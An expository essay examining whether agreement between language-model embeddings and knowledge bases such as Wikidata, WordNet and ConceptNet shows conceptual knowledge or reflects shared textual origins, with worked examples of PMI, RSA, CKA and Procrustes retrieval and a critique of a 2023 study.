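# Shared origins as an explanation for the matching geometry of text embeddings and knowledge bases

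## Text embeddings, knowledge bases and how their geometry is compared

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model trained on text assigns to a word or passage. The numbers are coordinates in a space that usually has several hundred dimensions, and words with related meanings tend to be close together in it. For example, *dog* is near *cat*, and both are far from *truck*. A knowledge base, such as WordNet, ConceptNet or Wikidata, is a curated store of relations between concepts, like "a dog is an animal". Concepts in a knowledge base can also be near or far apart, depending on how many relations it takes to connect them. The chain of relations from *dog* to *cat* is shorter than the one from *dog* to *truck*.

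Text embeddings and knowledge bases often arrange concepts in similar ways. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared 21 language models with Wikidata and took the match as strong evidence that the models learn to organise concepts much as people do. But people write the models' training text and also fill the knowledge bases, sometimes from the same text, and this alone could explain the match. An embedding and a knowledge base have a *shared origin* if they rest on the same texts, word statistics or people, or if one supplies data to the other. To judge how much of a match comes from a shared origin, we need to know what matches and how researchers measure it. They measure *agreement*, the degree to which two sources put the same pairs of words close together or far apart.

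### Vectors learned from context

The usual illustration is word2vec, a program from Google. Its best-known training method, skip-gram, moves through a text word by word and predicts, from each word, the words a few places before and after it. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give every word $w$ an input vector $v_w$ and every possible neighbour $c$ an output vector $v'_c$, and set the probability of finding $c$ near $w$ to

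$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(v'_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_u \exp(v'_u \cdot v_w)}$$

where $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors until the neighbours that really occur get high probabilities. The sum over the vocabulary is expensive, so in practice the program often solves an easier task, negative sampling: it learns to tell each real neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random (5 to 20 of them for small datasets, 2 to 5 for large ones). Neighbours further off count for less. The method in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), an earlier word2vec paper, samples them less often because they usually have less to do with the word.

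A model learns similar vectors for *dog* and *cat* if it is trained to predict *vet* and *fur* from both. Nobody labels the words' meanings, yet Mikolov and colleagues report that the vector for *Madrid* minus the one for *Spain* plus the one for *France* is closer to the vector for *Paris* than to that of any other word.

Word2vec and GloVe, another common method, produce static embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. *Bat* has the same vector whether it means the animal or the thing a cricketer holds. A language model also starts from a fixed table of vectors, but its layers then mix in information from the surrounding text, so the vector at *bat* deep inside the model differs from sentence to sentence. Ways to get one vector per word from such a model include feeding in the word alone and averaging over many sentences. Xu, Zhang and colleagues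 (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave a model worked examples followed by a description of a concept, and took the vector from which it predicted the word. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, these vectors from the model LLaMA3-70B reached a rank correlation of 0.776 with the human ratings, against 0.464 for the static embedding FastText. The gap reflects a far larger model as well as a different way of extracting the vector, but it is big enough that anyone who refers to "the embedding of *dog*" should specify which embedding they mean.

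### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

What skip-gram learns from is co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other. Raw counts mislead, since *the* appears near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed rate with the rate that the two words' separate frequencies predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

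Suppose a small corpus yields 10,000 pairs of a centre word and a neighbour. *Dog* is the centre word in 100 of them, *bark* is the neighbour in 50, and 20 pairs have both. If the words were independent, we would expect 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 pairs with both. The actual count is 40 times that, so the PMI is log₂ 40, or about 5.3. *The* is the neighbour in 1,000 pairs, and 10 of those have *dog* as the centre word. That equals the number expected by chance, so the PMI is zero. *Engine* is the neighbour in 200 pairs, and one of those has *dog* as the centre word. Two would be expected by chance, so the PMI is −1.

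Negative PMI values are hard to trust. Singh (2024), in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of two words that each have a probability of one in a million. By chance, they would make up one pair in a trillion, and no ordinary corpus is large enough to show that the true rate is lower. A common remedy, positive PMI, sets every negative value to zero. PMI is also too high for rare words. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* corrects this by raising the neighbour counts to the power 0.75 before computing probabilities. Word2vec uses the same exponent when it draws its random words.

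A word's PMI values with every possible neighbour form a very long vector. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, describes older embeddings that researchers built by computing such vectors from counts and compressing them to fewer dimensions. Prediction replaced explicit counting, but Allen notes that the vectors from word2vec and GloVe still reflect co-occurrence statistics.

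### Distances in a knowledge base

A knowledge base stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as ⟨Edinburgh, capital_of, Scotland⟩. These triples form a knowledge graph, with concepts as nodes and relations as labelled edges between them. WN18, an extract of WordNet that researchers often use for tests, has 40,943 nodes, 18 kinds of relation and about 151,000 triples (Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar, 2018, *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*).

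Those triples don't contain distances, so the analyst has to construct them. A simple measure is path length, the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes. It is easy to check by hand, but it is crude. An *is a* edge counts the same as a *used for* edge, and unrelated things are only two steps apart if they share a node with thousands of connections. Many pairs also tie, because path lengths are small whole numbers.

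The alternative is a graph embedding, which learns a vector for each node from the edges. TransE, the simplest method of this kind, learns a vector for every node and relation so that, in a true triple, the subject vector $h$ plus the relation vector $r$ is close to the object vector $t$. It scores a triple $(h, r, t)$ by $-\lVert h + r - t\rVert_1$, the negative sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of $h + r$ and $t$, and is trained to score true triples higher than made-up false ones.

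If *dog* and *cat* both stand in the relation *is a* to *animal*, TransE must place both vectors near *animal* minus *is a*, and therefore near each other. This matters for comparisons with text. Chandrahas and colleagues count many-to-one relations like this among the things TransE captures badly, because it blurs siblings together, but the blurring is useful to someone who wants similar concepts to be neighbours. They also found that, given the same facts, TransE and its relatives produce node vectors that point in all directions, while ComplEx, which multiplies vectors where TransE adds them, produces node vectors that crowd into a narrow cone. The geometry of Wikidata's vectors therefore depends partly on the algorithm used to produce them.

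### Representational similarity analysis, worked by hand

A text embedding might have 300 dimensions and a graph embedding 200. The dimensions of one don't correspond to those of the other, so their coordinates can't be compared directly. Neuroscientists had the same problem when comparing brain recordings with computer models. *Representational geometry*, a review from that field, describes a solution called representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the distances between items separately within each source and then correlates the two sets of distances.

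For $N$ words, each source gives a square table of distances. The table is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, which leaves $N(N-1)/2$ distinct entries, one per pair of words. Four words give six pairs, and 20,000 words give about 200 million. RSA matches the entries from the two tables pair by pair and computes a correlation, typically Spearman's, which replaces each distance with its rank among the distances from the same source.

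The example below uses the words *dog*, *cat*, *car* and *truck*, with invented embedding distances. The path lengths come from a small taxonomy in which *dog* and *cat* are under *animal*, *car* and *truck* are under *vehicle*, and *animal* and *vehicle* are under *thing*. *Dog* is therefore two steps from *cat* and four from *car*. Tied values each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Pair | Embedding distance | Rank | Path length | Rank |
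|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| car–truck | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| dog–car | 0.70 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| dog–truck | 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| cat–car | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| cat–truck | 0.85 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |

The mean rank in both columns is 3.5. Subtracting it from every rank gives two deviations per row, and the products of these pairs sum to 12. The squared deviations sum to 17.5 for the embedding and 12 for the paths. The correlation is therefore 12 / √(17.5 × 12), or 0.83.

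The score of 0.83 is the highest possible here. The embedding already puts the two same-category pairs closest, and the missing 0.17 comes from ties among the path lengths, which no embedding with six different distances can reproduce. With so few words, changing one distance can change the score a lot. If the *dog–car* distance had been 0.25, between those of the first two pairs, the correlation would have dropped to 0.62. A score of 0.83 is also weak evidence of a match, because randomly shuffling the four labels on one side would produce it one time in three.

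An RSA similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing which statistic was used. In the RSA part of their study, Christiansen and colleagues compared the two lists of distances by cosine similarity, without ranking them or subtracting the mean. Distances are never negative, so two such lists point in broadly the same direction even when different pairs are close in each. For the four words in the table, the cosine is 0.99. If the taxonomy instead paired *dog* with *car* and *cat* with *truck*, the rank correlation would fall to −0.41, but the cosine would still be 0.83.

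### Centred kernel alignment and Procrustes retrieval

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares relations between items, but uses inner products where RSA uses distances. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with one row per word and one column per dimension, and subtract from each column its mean. In the linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend,

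$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when pairs of words with a large inner product in one space also have a large one in the other. Unrelated vectors do not score zero, however. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that their expected score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. CKA needs vectors, or at least a table of inner products, on both sides, so path lengths have to go through some conversion first. RSA can take them as they are.

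The third approach tests whether one space can be rotated to line up with the other. Finding the best rotation for two sets of matched points is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Christiansen and colleagues used 20,000 common English words that had entries in Wikidata. They reduced the language-model vectors to the same number of dimensions as the graph embedding with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. They fitted one rotation and one overall scaling factor on 16,000 of the words, then applied both to the language-model vectors of the remaining 4,000. For each of these words, they checked whether its graph vector was among the $k$ nearest to its transformed language-model vector. Precision at $k$ is the share of words that pass this check. With $k$ = 50, random guessing among 4,000 candidates would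 succeed 1.25% of the time.

The rotation was fitted without the 4,000 test words, so a hit means that the alignment between the two spaces carries over to new words. This is a more concrete result than a correlation over millions of pairs, but the test is lenient at large $k$, where landing in the right neighbourhood is enough.

### What the measures ignore

All three approaches ignore rotation, as they should, since the axes of an embedding are arbitrary. RSA also ignores overall size because it uses ranks, and CKA does so through its denominator. The Procrustes method ignores size only if the analyst adds a scaling factor, as Christiansen and colleagues did. Shifting all the points together doesn't affect CKA, which subtracts the mean, but its effect on RSA depends on the distance used. A shift leaves straight-line distances unchanged but alters the angles used in cosine distance, as Klabunde,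 Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures.

A measure that ignores every reversible linear distortion, including stretching some directions more than others, ignores too much. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure gives the same score to all representations that have at least as many dimensions as items and whose item vectors are linearly independent.

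RSA with ranks keeps only the order of the distances, so it discards some information that CKA keeps. If all four animal–vehicle distances in the table were multiplied by ten, the rank correlation would stay at 0.83, but the CKA score would change. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that RSA and linear CKA start from the same table of similarities but discard different information in their last steps, so their results can differ.

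A knowledge base records *how* two concepts are related, but path length and distance in a graph embedding keep only how near they are. *Dog* might be equally close to *animal* and to *bone*, and the distances would not distinguish the two relations. This information is lost before any of these calculations begins, and for the present topic it may be the bigger loss. Agreement in geometry is therefore agreement about nearness, which co-occurrence also captures well.

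A better measure also can't make up for a bad choice of items. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) tested this on speech, where the acoustics of vowels provide an independent reference. Trained models recovered the layout of vowels better than simple spectral features did, with a gap of 0.0545. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. These figures can't be assumed to hold for words, but a study that keeps only common single English words with a Wikidata entry is also choosing which items to compare.

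### A match and its cause

Even a careful similarity score doesn't show why two sets of representations match. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two scrambled copies of a trained image-recognition network by adding heavy random noise to its parameters, then ran both on the same 20 pictures. In the first layer, the CKA was 0.99 between the scrambled networks, but 0.95 between the trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it, which do have a lot in common. The scrambled networks scored nearly perfectly just because both still represented similar pictures similarly.

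An embedding and a knowledge base describe the same subject and draw on some of the same sources, though they do not receive a common set of pictures. Their geometry could match because both describe the same world, because both reflect the habits of the people who write about it, or because material was copied from one to the other. The similarity score does not measure how much each of these contributed.

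## The argument from geometric agreement to model knowledge

Researchers have used matching geometry to argue that language models know something about the world. The clearest case is Christiansen and colleagues' 2023 comparison of language models with Wikidata. They cite a survey that asked AI researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51% said yes and 49% said no. Those who said no attributed the models' performance to memorisation and pattern matching, while those who said yes attributed it to something more like human knowledge of how concepts relate. Christiansen and colleagues used Wikidata as the record of that human knowledge.

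### Twenty-one language models and three graph embeddings

The models came from four families: five sizes of OPT, six of Pythia, five of BERT, and a GPT group of four sizes of GPT-2 plus OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The smallest had 4.4 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models were compared with three ready-made graph embeddings of Wikidata. BigGraph has 200 dimensions and covers Wikidata as of March 2019. TransE and ComplEx have 512 dimensions and cover a smaller extract, Wikidata5m.

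Christiansen and colleagues fitted the rotation on 80% of their words and tested retrieval on the rest. A random first guess would be right one time in 4,000. The table gives precision in the top 50 for the largest model in each family, where random guessing would score 1.25%.

| Model | BigGraph | ComplEx | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 27.6% | 47.8% | 65.1% |
| OPT-6.7B | 20.3% | 44.4% | 52.9% |
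| BERT-base | 23.9% | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 12.6% | 22.8% | 23.5% |

The scores range from ten to about 52 times the guessing rate. But the choice of graph embedding matters as much as the choice of model. The score for ada-002 more than doubles between BigGraph and TransE, although both represent Wikidata. None of these percentages therefore measures how much of Wikidata a model "knows".

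Precision generally rose with model size. Straight lines fitted to precision against size sloped upwards for about 94% of the 96 combinations of model family, graph embedding, number of candidates and mapping method. With the second mapping method, ridge regression, precision sometimes fell for the largest model in a family. Ridge regression predicts each graph coordinate separately and isn't restricted to rotations. The trend holds much better within families than between them. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, had higher precision than Pythia-6.9B on all three graph embeddings, despite being about a sixtieth of its size.

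Words with one meaning matched better than ambiguous ones. With ada-002 and TransE, precision in the top 50 was 81.3% for words with a single meaning in WordNet, 76.0% for words with two or three, and 67.5% for words with four or more. The order was the same for the other models and graph embeddings. This would be expected if an ambiguous word's single vector has to represent several concepts. These figures should not be compared with the table, because all three are above the 65.1% for the full list, which could hardly happen if the groups were just parts of the same test. Each group probably had only 400 test words, since all 36 figures reported for the groups are multiples of 1/400, allowing for rounding. With 400 words, guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

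A separate test used analogies such as "Hefei is to Anhui as Guiyang is to Guizhou" (each a Chinese city and its province), and scores again tended to rise with size. Christiansen and colleagues concluded that language models seem to induce, from raw text, the collective knowledge that knowledge bases record, which in their view "settles the debate about the capacities of large language models". They did not claim to have shown that anything inside the models is *about* the world, which they treated as a different question.

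The paper reports no control for word frequency or for overlap between the models' training text and Wikidata's sources. Using only common words narrows the range of frequencies, but a list of 20,000 still runs from words on every page to words that many readers meet a few times a year. The authors list a set of static word vectors as a baseline, but the main text doesn't give its score, which would have shown how much of the match needs a large language model. In their limitations section, they concede that many more variables than they examined probably affect the results.

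### The cosine between distance lists

The same paper also compares the spaces by RSA, but this evidence is much weaker. As in the four-word example, the uncentred cosine it uses can be high even when the wrong pairs are close. The size of this problem is easy to calculate for long lists.

Let $c_x$ be the spread of the embedding's distances (their standard deviation) as a fraction of their mean, let $c_y$ be the same for the graph, and let $r$ be the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Then

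$$\cos = \frac{1 + r\,c_x c_y}{\sqrt{(1+c_x^2)(1+c_y^2)}}$$

If each list has a spread of 20% of its mean, the cosine is 1/1.04, or about 0.96, when the lists are uncorrelated ($r = 0$). It rises to 0.98 when $r$ is 0.5 and to 1 when $r$ is 1, so going from no correlation to a perfect one changes the cosine by only about 0.04.

The score can also rise with model size when agreement doesn't. Suppose a larger model spaces its words more evenly, so that its distances have a spread of 10%, while the graph's stay at 20%. With no correlation at all, the cosine rises from 0.962 to 0.976. At the original spread, reaching that score would require a correlation of 0.37. This could realistically happen, because larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, and distances between random points become more even as dimensions are added. Christiansen and colleagues put their RSA scores in a supplement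 and describe the trend as similar to the one for retrieval, but it adds little evidence unless one also knows the spreads.

The retrieval results do not have this flaw, because a large average distance common to all pairs does not help identify a word's own graph vector among 4,000 candidates. The argument can therefore rely on the retrieval results alone.

Switching to a rank correlation fixes the problem with the mean, but zero may still be the wrong baseline. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared 18 water words with temperatures inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. They used differences between pairs of vectors, such as the step from *icy water* to *boiling water* and the step from 1 °C to 100 °C. The rank correlation between the two patterns of steps was 0.62. When they shuffled the labels, it still averaged 0.31, because two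 steps that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the words are. The real score was well above the shuffled ones, 95% of which fell below 0.41, but a reader who assumed a baseline of zero would have thought the match much stronger than it was.

The shuffled score is a null baseline, the agreement expected if a specified link between the two sources were absent. Shuffling the labels removes every connection between the words in the two sources, including any that come from shared texts or word statistics, as does random guessing among 4,000 candidates. A model can therefore beat either baseline by a wide margin whether it has learned what people know about dogs or only which words tend to appear with *dog*.

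### The argument in premises

Christiansen and colleagues don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument. Reconstructed, it needs something like the following steps:

1. Language models and Wikidata place the same words near each other far more often than chance would produce.
2. Wikidata's arrangement of concepts reflects how people understand them.
3. Wikidata is an independent standard, so a model that had learned only the surface patterns of its training text would not match it this well.
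4. The best explanation of the match is therefore that the models have learned how people organise concepts.
5. Organising concepts in this way is part of understanding them.
6. Language models therefore have some of that understanding.

The retrieval results support the first premise well. The second premise is an idealisation, because Wikidata also holds dates, web addresses and much other cataloguing data that isn't part of a theory of dogs, but it seems fair to grant the premise for common words. The fifth premise comes from inferential semantics, the philosophical view that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. Many philosophers reject this view, and retrieval scores can't settle whether it is correct.

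The argument depends mainly on the premise that Wikidata is independent, which the paper never defends. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model with real conceptual knowledge would match Wikidata this well 90% of the time, and a model with only surface patterns would do so 5% of the time. The match should then multiply the odds in favour of knowledge by 18. Now suppose the model with only surface patterns would match it this well 80% of the time, because the same texts and word statistics shaped Wikidata too. The same retrieval scores should then multiply the odds by only 1.125.

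There is good reason to doubt that the text embeddings and the knowledge base are independent. Wikidata's items link to Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia is commonly used as training text. Their geometries could also match because both describe the same world, but the match alone doesn't favour that explanation over a shared source.

Two systems trained separately, with no contact between them, can still learn from related material, so separate training does not establish independence. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that embeddings of text, images, sound and brain activity have similar geometry even though each comes from its own data and training procedure. They reject the inference, made by some researchers, that this shared geometry captures a fundamental level of reality. They argue that the similarity might come from the embedding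 algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the fact that people on Earth produced all the data. The inference they reject is broader than one drawn from a match with Wikidata, but their objection applies to both.

### Three readings of the conclusion

"The model has learned what the knowledge base contains" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

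- Reading (a): the relations are readable from the embedding.
- Reading (b): the embedding holds the relations beyond what word frequency and pair counts supply.
- Reading (c): the agreement is separate evidence, not derived from the knowledge base or its sources.

For reading (a), it is enough to show that the embedding predicts new items better than chance. A shared origin is no objection to this reading, because it does not concern how the relations got into the embedding. Reading (b) requires showing that the embedding does better on the same items than a baseline built from frequencies and co-occurrence counts. Reading (c) requires information about the origins of both the embedding and the knowledge base, or an experiment that changes those origins.

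Either (b) or (c) can hold without the other, so (c) is not a stronger version of (b). A model trained on a copy of Wikidata might reproduce relations that pair counts would not reveal, which would support (b) and rule out (c). Conversely, vectors built only from pair counts in nineteenth-century novels might match a family tree of animals that biologists later worked out from DNA. That match would be separate evidence about animals, as (c) requires, but (b) would be false.

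The retrieval results of Christiansen and colleagues establish reading (a) for common English words. Their conclusion also requires (b), at least for patterns as simple as word counts, to rule out pattern matching, and (c) to rule out memorisation of the knowledge base's own contents, but the paper tests neither.

### Later comparisons with knowledge graphs

More recent studies have better methods and newer models, and most of them still support only reading (a).

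Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, looked for directions inside a model that stand for concepts. To find the direction for *apple*, they ran sentences from Wikipedia's article on apples and random sentences from other articles through a language model. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets of internal vectors with a flat boundary, and used the direction perpendicular to that boundary to represent *apple*. They did this for 47 kinds of sport, 23 of fruit and 31 of motor vehicle from WordNet, matched to Wikidata items. Then they drew three concepts at a time, two from the same category and one from another, and checked which two directions were most alike. With the language model RoBERTa, pairs of fruits were the closest pair 92% of the time, pairs of motor vehicles 94% and pairs of sports 63%. Pairs from different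 categories were the closest 10% of the time. Picking at random would give 33% for every kind of pair.

The authors call this direct evidence that models and people organise concepts alike. It is good evidence for (a). But sentences about apples and sentences about pears share a lot of vocabulary, so simple word counts might well sort them too, and the study doesn't include word counts as a baseline. The researchers also used the graph to choose some of the data. If a concept's own article was too short, they added sentences from articles on its Wikidata subclasses, so the sentences for a broad concept could come from articles on narrower ones.

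The same study tested image models and found similar scores. The model data2vec scored 95% for fruit and 92% for motor vehicles. Although these models used pictures instead of text, they still shared an origin with the test's standard, WordNet's hierarchy, because they had trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures organised by that hierarchy.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) reports a different kind of dependence. It treats a concept as a set of attributes, and one concept falls under another if it has the other's attributes. An eagle, for example, has all the attributes that make something a bird. Xiong found a direction for each attribute in three language models, scored every concept on every attribute, and used the scores to predict which concepts WordNet places under which. On animals, the predictions from Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1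 score of 77.1 (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true relations found). Random directions scored 47.3, and a simpler method based on averages scored 66.7. The score was lower, at 69.6, in the more abstract domain of cognition.

WordNet has no list of attributes, so Xiong had another language model, GPT-4o, write the attributes and label which concepts have them. Those labels determined the directions, so some of the hierarchy in Llama's vectors may have come from GPT-4o's labels. The result still supports (a), with that reservation, but it can't support (b) without a control for frequency or co-occurrence. As for (c), the procedure adds GPT-4o as a third source trained on much the same kind of text.

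The most careful test of (a) is probably by Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia in four Llama and Qwen models, with the people and organisations in their data drawn from Wikidata. For each type of link, they learned a linear map from the model's vector for the lower concept to its vector for the higher one, and used the map in reverse to find a direction for "part of Japan" and so on. They trained and tested the maps on separate branches. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. Averaged over the five subject areas, the models' accuracy at picking the right parent was between 0.74 and 0.84. It was below 0.02 when the parents were shuffled among concepts at the same level, so the method does more than distinguish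 levels such as city and country.

They then tested whether the models use these directions, for example by subtracting "part of France" from the vector for *Paris*, adding "part of Germany", and checking whether the model then preferred Germany. With Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. The largest model, Qwen3 14B, was much harder to steer. On organisms, its reading accuracy was 80% but its steering success rate was only 12%, so a relation can be easy to read from a model that makes little use of it, at least along that direction.

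This goes beyond a match in geometry because it connects the geometry to what the model does. But it is not evidence for or against (b) or (c), because a direction learned from word counts could steer a model just as well as one learned in some deeper way. Sakata and colleagues also kept only the facts that each model already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. That is sensible for studying how a model stores knowledge, but it means the accuracies don't measure how much of Wikidata a model has learned.

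The evidence on reading (b) is mixed. Xu and colleagues provide some support, although they compared models with human judgements rather than a knowledge graph. Besides the SimLex-999 ratings, they used people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. Vectors from LLaMA3-70B predicted 52.4% of the choices, against 43.5% for the static embedding FastText and 33.3% for guessing. Static vectors mostly reflect co-occurrence, so the gap suggests that the larger model's vectors reflect something more. But the gap could also come from the enormous differences between the two models in size and amount of training text. Against (b), Nava and Wyart (2026) found in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that a simple model of word-pair counts reproduces much of the WordNet-like layout in Gemma 2B.

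None of these studies was designed to test (c), and in one recent case the data make such a test impossible. Bisliouk, Nosova and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Biomedical Texts and Knowledge Graphs*, linked passages from medical papers to facts in a database of how chemicals affect genes. They left the text and graph embeddings unchanged, learned only a projection between them, and judged it by whether passages retrieved the right facts and facts retrieved the right passages. A linear projection from text into the graph's space, the simplest kind, worked best. The choice of text model made little difference. This counts slightly against using alignment to measure what a particular model knows, though the models may just know similar things.

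The dataset contains 22,293 pairs of a passage and a fact. A curator added each fact to the database after reading a paper that reported it, and the paired passage comes from a paper that the database cites for that fact. This is ideal for a search tool that aims to find the source of a fact, but the match provides no independent evidence for the fact, because the fact came from the passage.

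## Where knowledge bases get their content

The curators of that chemical database recorded which paper each fact came from. This record, called the fact's *provenance*, makes a shared origin easy to see. General-purpose knowledge bases have less complete records, but their makers have described their sources well enough to judge roughly how far each one depends on text also used to train models.

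An embedding and a knowledge base can come to share an origin by five routes:

1. *Extraction*: people or programs take the knowledge base's content from text that models also train on.
2. *Inclusion*: the training text contains the knowledge base, or web pages that display it.
3. *Mixing*: someone builds one set of vectors from text and the knowledge base together.
4. *Common recipe*: an analyst turns both into vectors by the same procedure, which can leave the same marks on each.
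5. *Model authorship*: a language model writes the knowledge base.

An analyst can avoid mixing and a common recipe by choosing different vectors, since both affect only the vectors. That doesn't work for extraction, inclusion and model authorship, because they affect what the knowledge base contains or what the model was trained on.

### ConceptNet

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from volunteers. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, list seven sources for their version:

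- Open Mind Common Sense and its sister projects in other languages
- Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary, in several languages
- games designed to collect common knowledge from the players
- Open Multilingual WordNet, which joins WordNet to its counterparts in other languages
- JMDict, a dictionary from Japanese into several languages
- OpenCyc, a hierarchy of categories from a decades-old project to write common sense in formal logic
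- part of DBpedia, a collection of facts from Wikipedia

ConceptNet has over 21 million edges, and 18.1 million of them (up to 86%) come from parsing Wiktionary, a dictionary that anyone can read on the web.

That figure probably overstates Wiktionary's importance for comparing common English words, because much of what Wiktionary adds is vocabulary in other languages, 83 of which have at least 10,000 nodes each. The volunteers and the games supply many of the everyday relations, such as "a wheel is part of a car" and "a car is used for driving". Speer and colleagues don't break down the English content by source, but an analyst could do so from the graph.

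The volunteers' facts depend less on existing text. Someone who tells the project that a net is used for catching fish writes the sentence themselves rather than copying it from a corpus, though plenty of people have written something like it elsewhere.

ConceptNet also contains WordNet and part of DBpedia, so an embedding's matches with all three are not independent evidence. Such overlaps are common. In *CSKG*, Ilievski, Szekely and Zhang (2020) surveyed ten sources of common-sense knowledge before merging seven into one graph. ConceptNet, the automatically extracted WebChild and the picture collections Visual Genome and ImageNet all had links to WordNet.

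### WordNet

WordNet depends much less on text corpora. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) describe in *Introduction to WordNet* how psychologists and linguists at Princeton began it in 1985, partly to test whether theories of how people store words would hold across the whole common vocabulary. One experiment that shaped the design found that people take longer to confirm that a canary can fly than that it can sing, and longer still that it has skin. The experimenters inferred that people store "can fly" with *bird* and "has skin" with *animal*, and look these facts up when they need them. Later results made this reading doubtful. People are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than that an ostrich is a bird, although both are one step from *bird* in the hierarchy. WordNet's makers kept the hierarchy anyway because they thought reaction times reflect how people use words as well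 as what the words mean.

Lexicographers wrote WordNet's entries. Their test for the hierarchy was whether native speakers of English accept a sentence such as "a maple is a kind of tree". This tests usage rather than botany, so *tree* passes easily, though Miller and colleagues remark that botanists have little use for the word.

Usage can't have settled everything, however. WordNet's chain from *bronco* up to *entity* had 13 terms, including *odd-toed ungulate* and *chordate*, and few native speakers could say whether an odd-toed ungulate is a kind of chordate. The lexicographers presumably relied on zoology for such terms. Without the unfamiliar terms above *bronco*, the chain is *bronco*, *pony*, *horse*, *animal*, *organism* and *entity*.

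The lexicographers also used two printed thesauri, revised editions of Rodale's *The Synonym Finder* and *Roget's International Thesaurus*. *Whither WordNet?*, a set of slides by Fellbaum and Miller looking back on the project, lists among its weaknesses that no sufficiently large corpus existed at the time, so lexicographers largely created the entries themselves. The lack of a corpus is useful here because it makes a match between text embeddings and WordNet hard to explain by copying. However, the lexicographers spoke the same language as the people who wrote the models' training text, and this different kind of link is harder to remove.

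Text became a source for WordNet later, through the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 samples of American writing from the early 1960s, totalling about a million words. *A Semantic Concordance* (Miller, Leacock and colleagues) describes a project to label the corpus's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with WordNet senses by hand. When WordNet lacked a word or sense, such as *hot-water heater*, the labeller left a comment and a lexicographer revised the entry. WordNet already had what the labellers needed a little over 96% of the time, so the corpus mainly filled gaps in a structure that others had built. *WordNet* (Miller, 1994) reports that the labellers had finished 103 of the Brown passages by then, but that most new entries were coming from COMLEX, a vocabulary that researchers at New York University were using.

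The corpus had a more lasting effect on the order of senses. According to WordNet's *CNTLIST(5)*, a manual page for version 3.0, the software numbers a word's senses by how often they occur in the labelled texts, which Princeton last updated in 2001. The numbering doesn't change any path length, but it can change which node an analyst picks. The labelling software offered five noun senses of *horse* in this order: a carpenter's frame, a chess piece, a piece of gymnastic equipment, heroin and the animal. An analyst who took the first sense from that list would compare the text vector for *horse* with the node for a carpenter's frame. Ordering senses by frequency makes the first sense more likely to be the one that dominates the text vector, which should raise the agreement between text embeddings and WordNet.

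### DBpedia, YAGO and Wikidata

DBpedia is the clearest example of extraction. Its software converts each line of a Wikipedia infobox (the summary box beside an article's text) into a triple. A model's training data may not include the infoboxes, because some tools for cleaning Wikipedia text discard them, but an article's opening sentences often give the same facts.

YAGO, first released in 2007, originally joined Wikipedia's categories to WordNet's hierarchy. Since version 4, released in 2020, it has taken its facts mainly from Wikidata. The origins it shares with a text embedding therefore depend on the version, so studies that use YAGO need to state which version they used.

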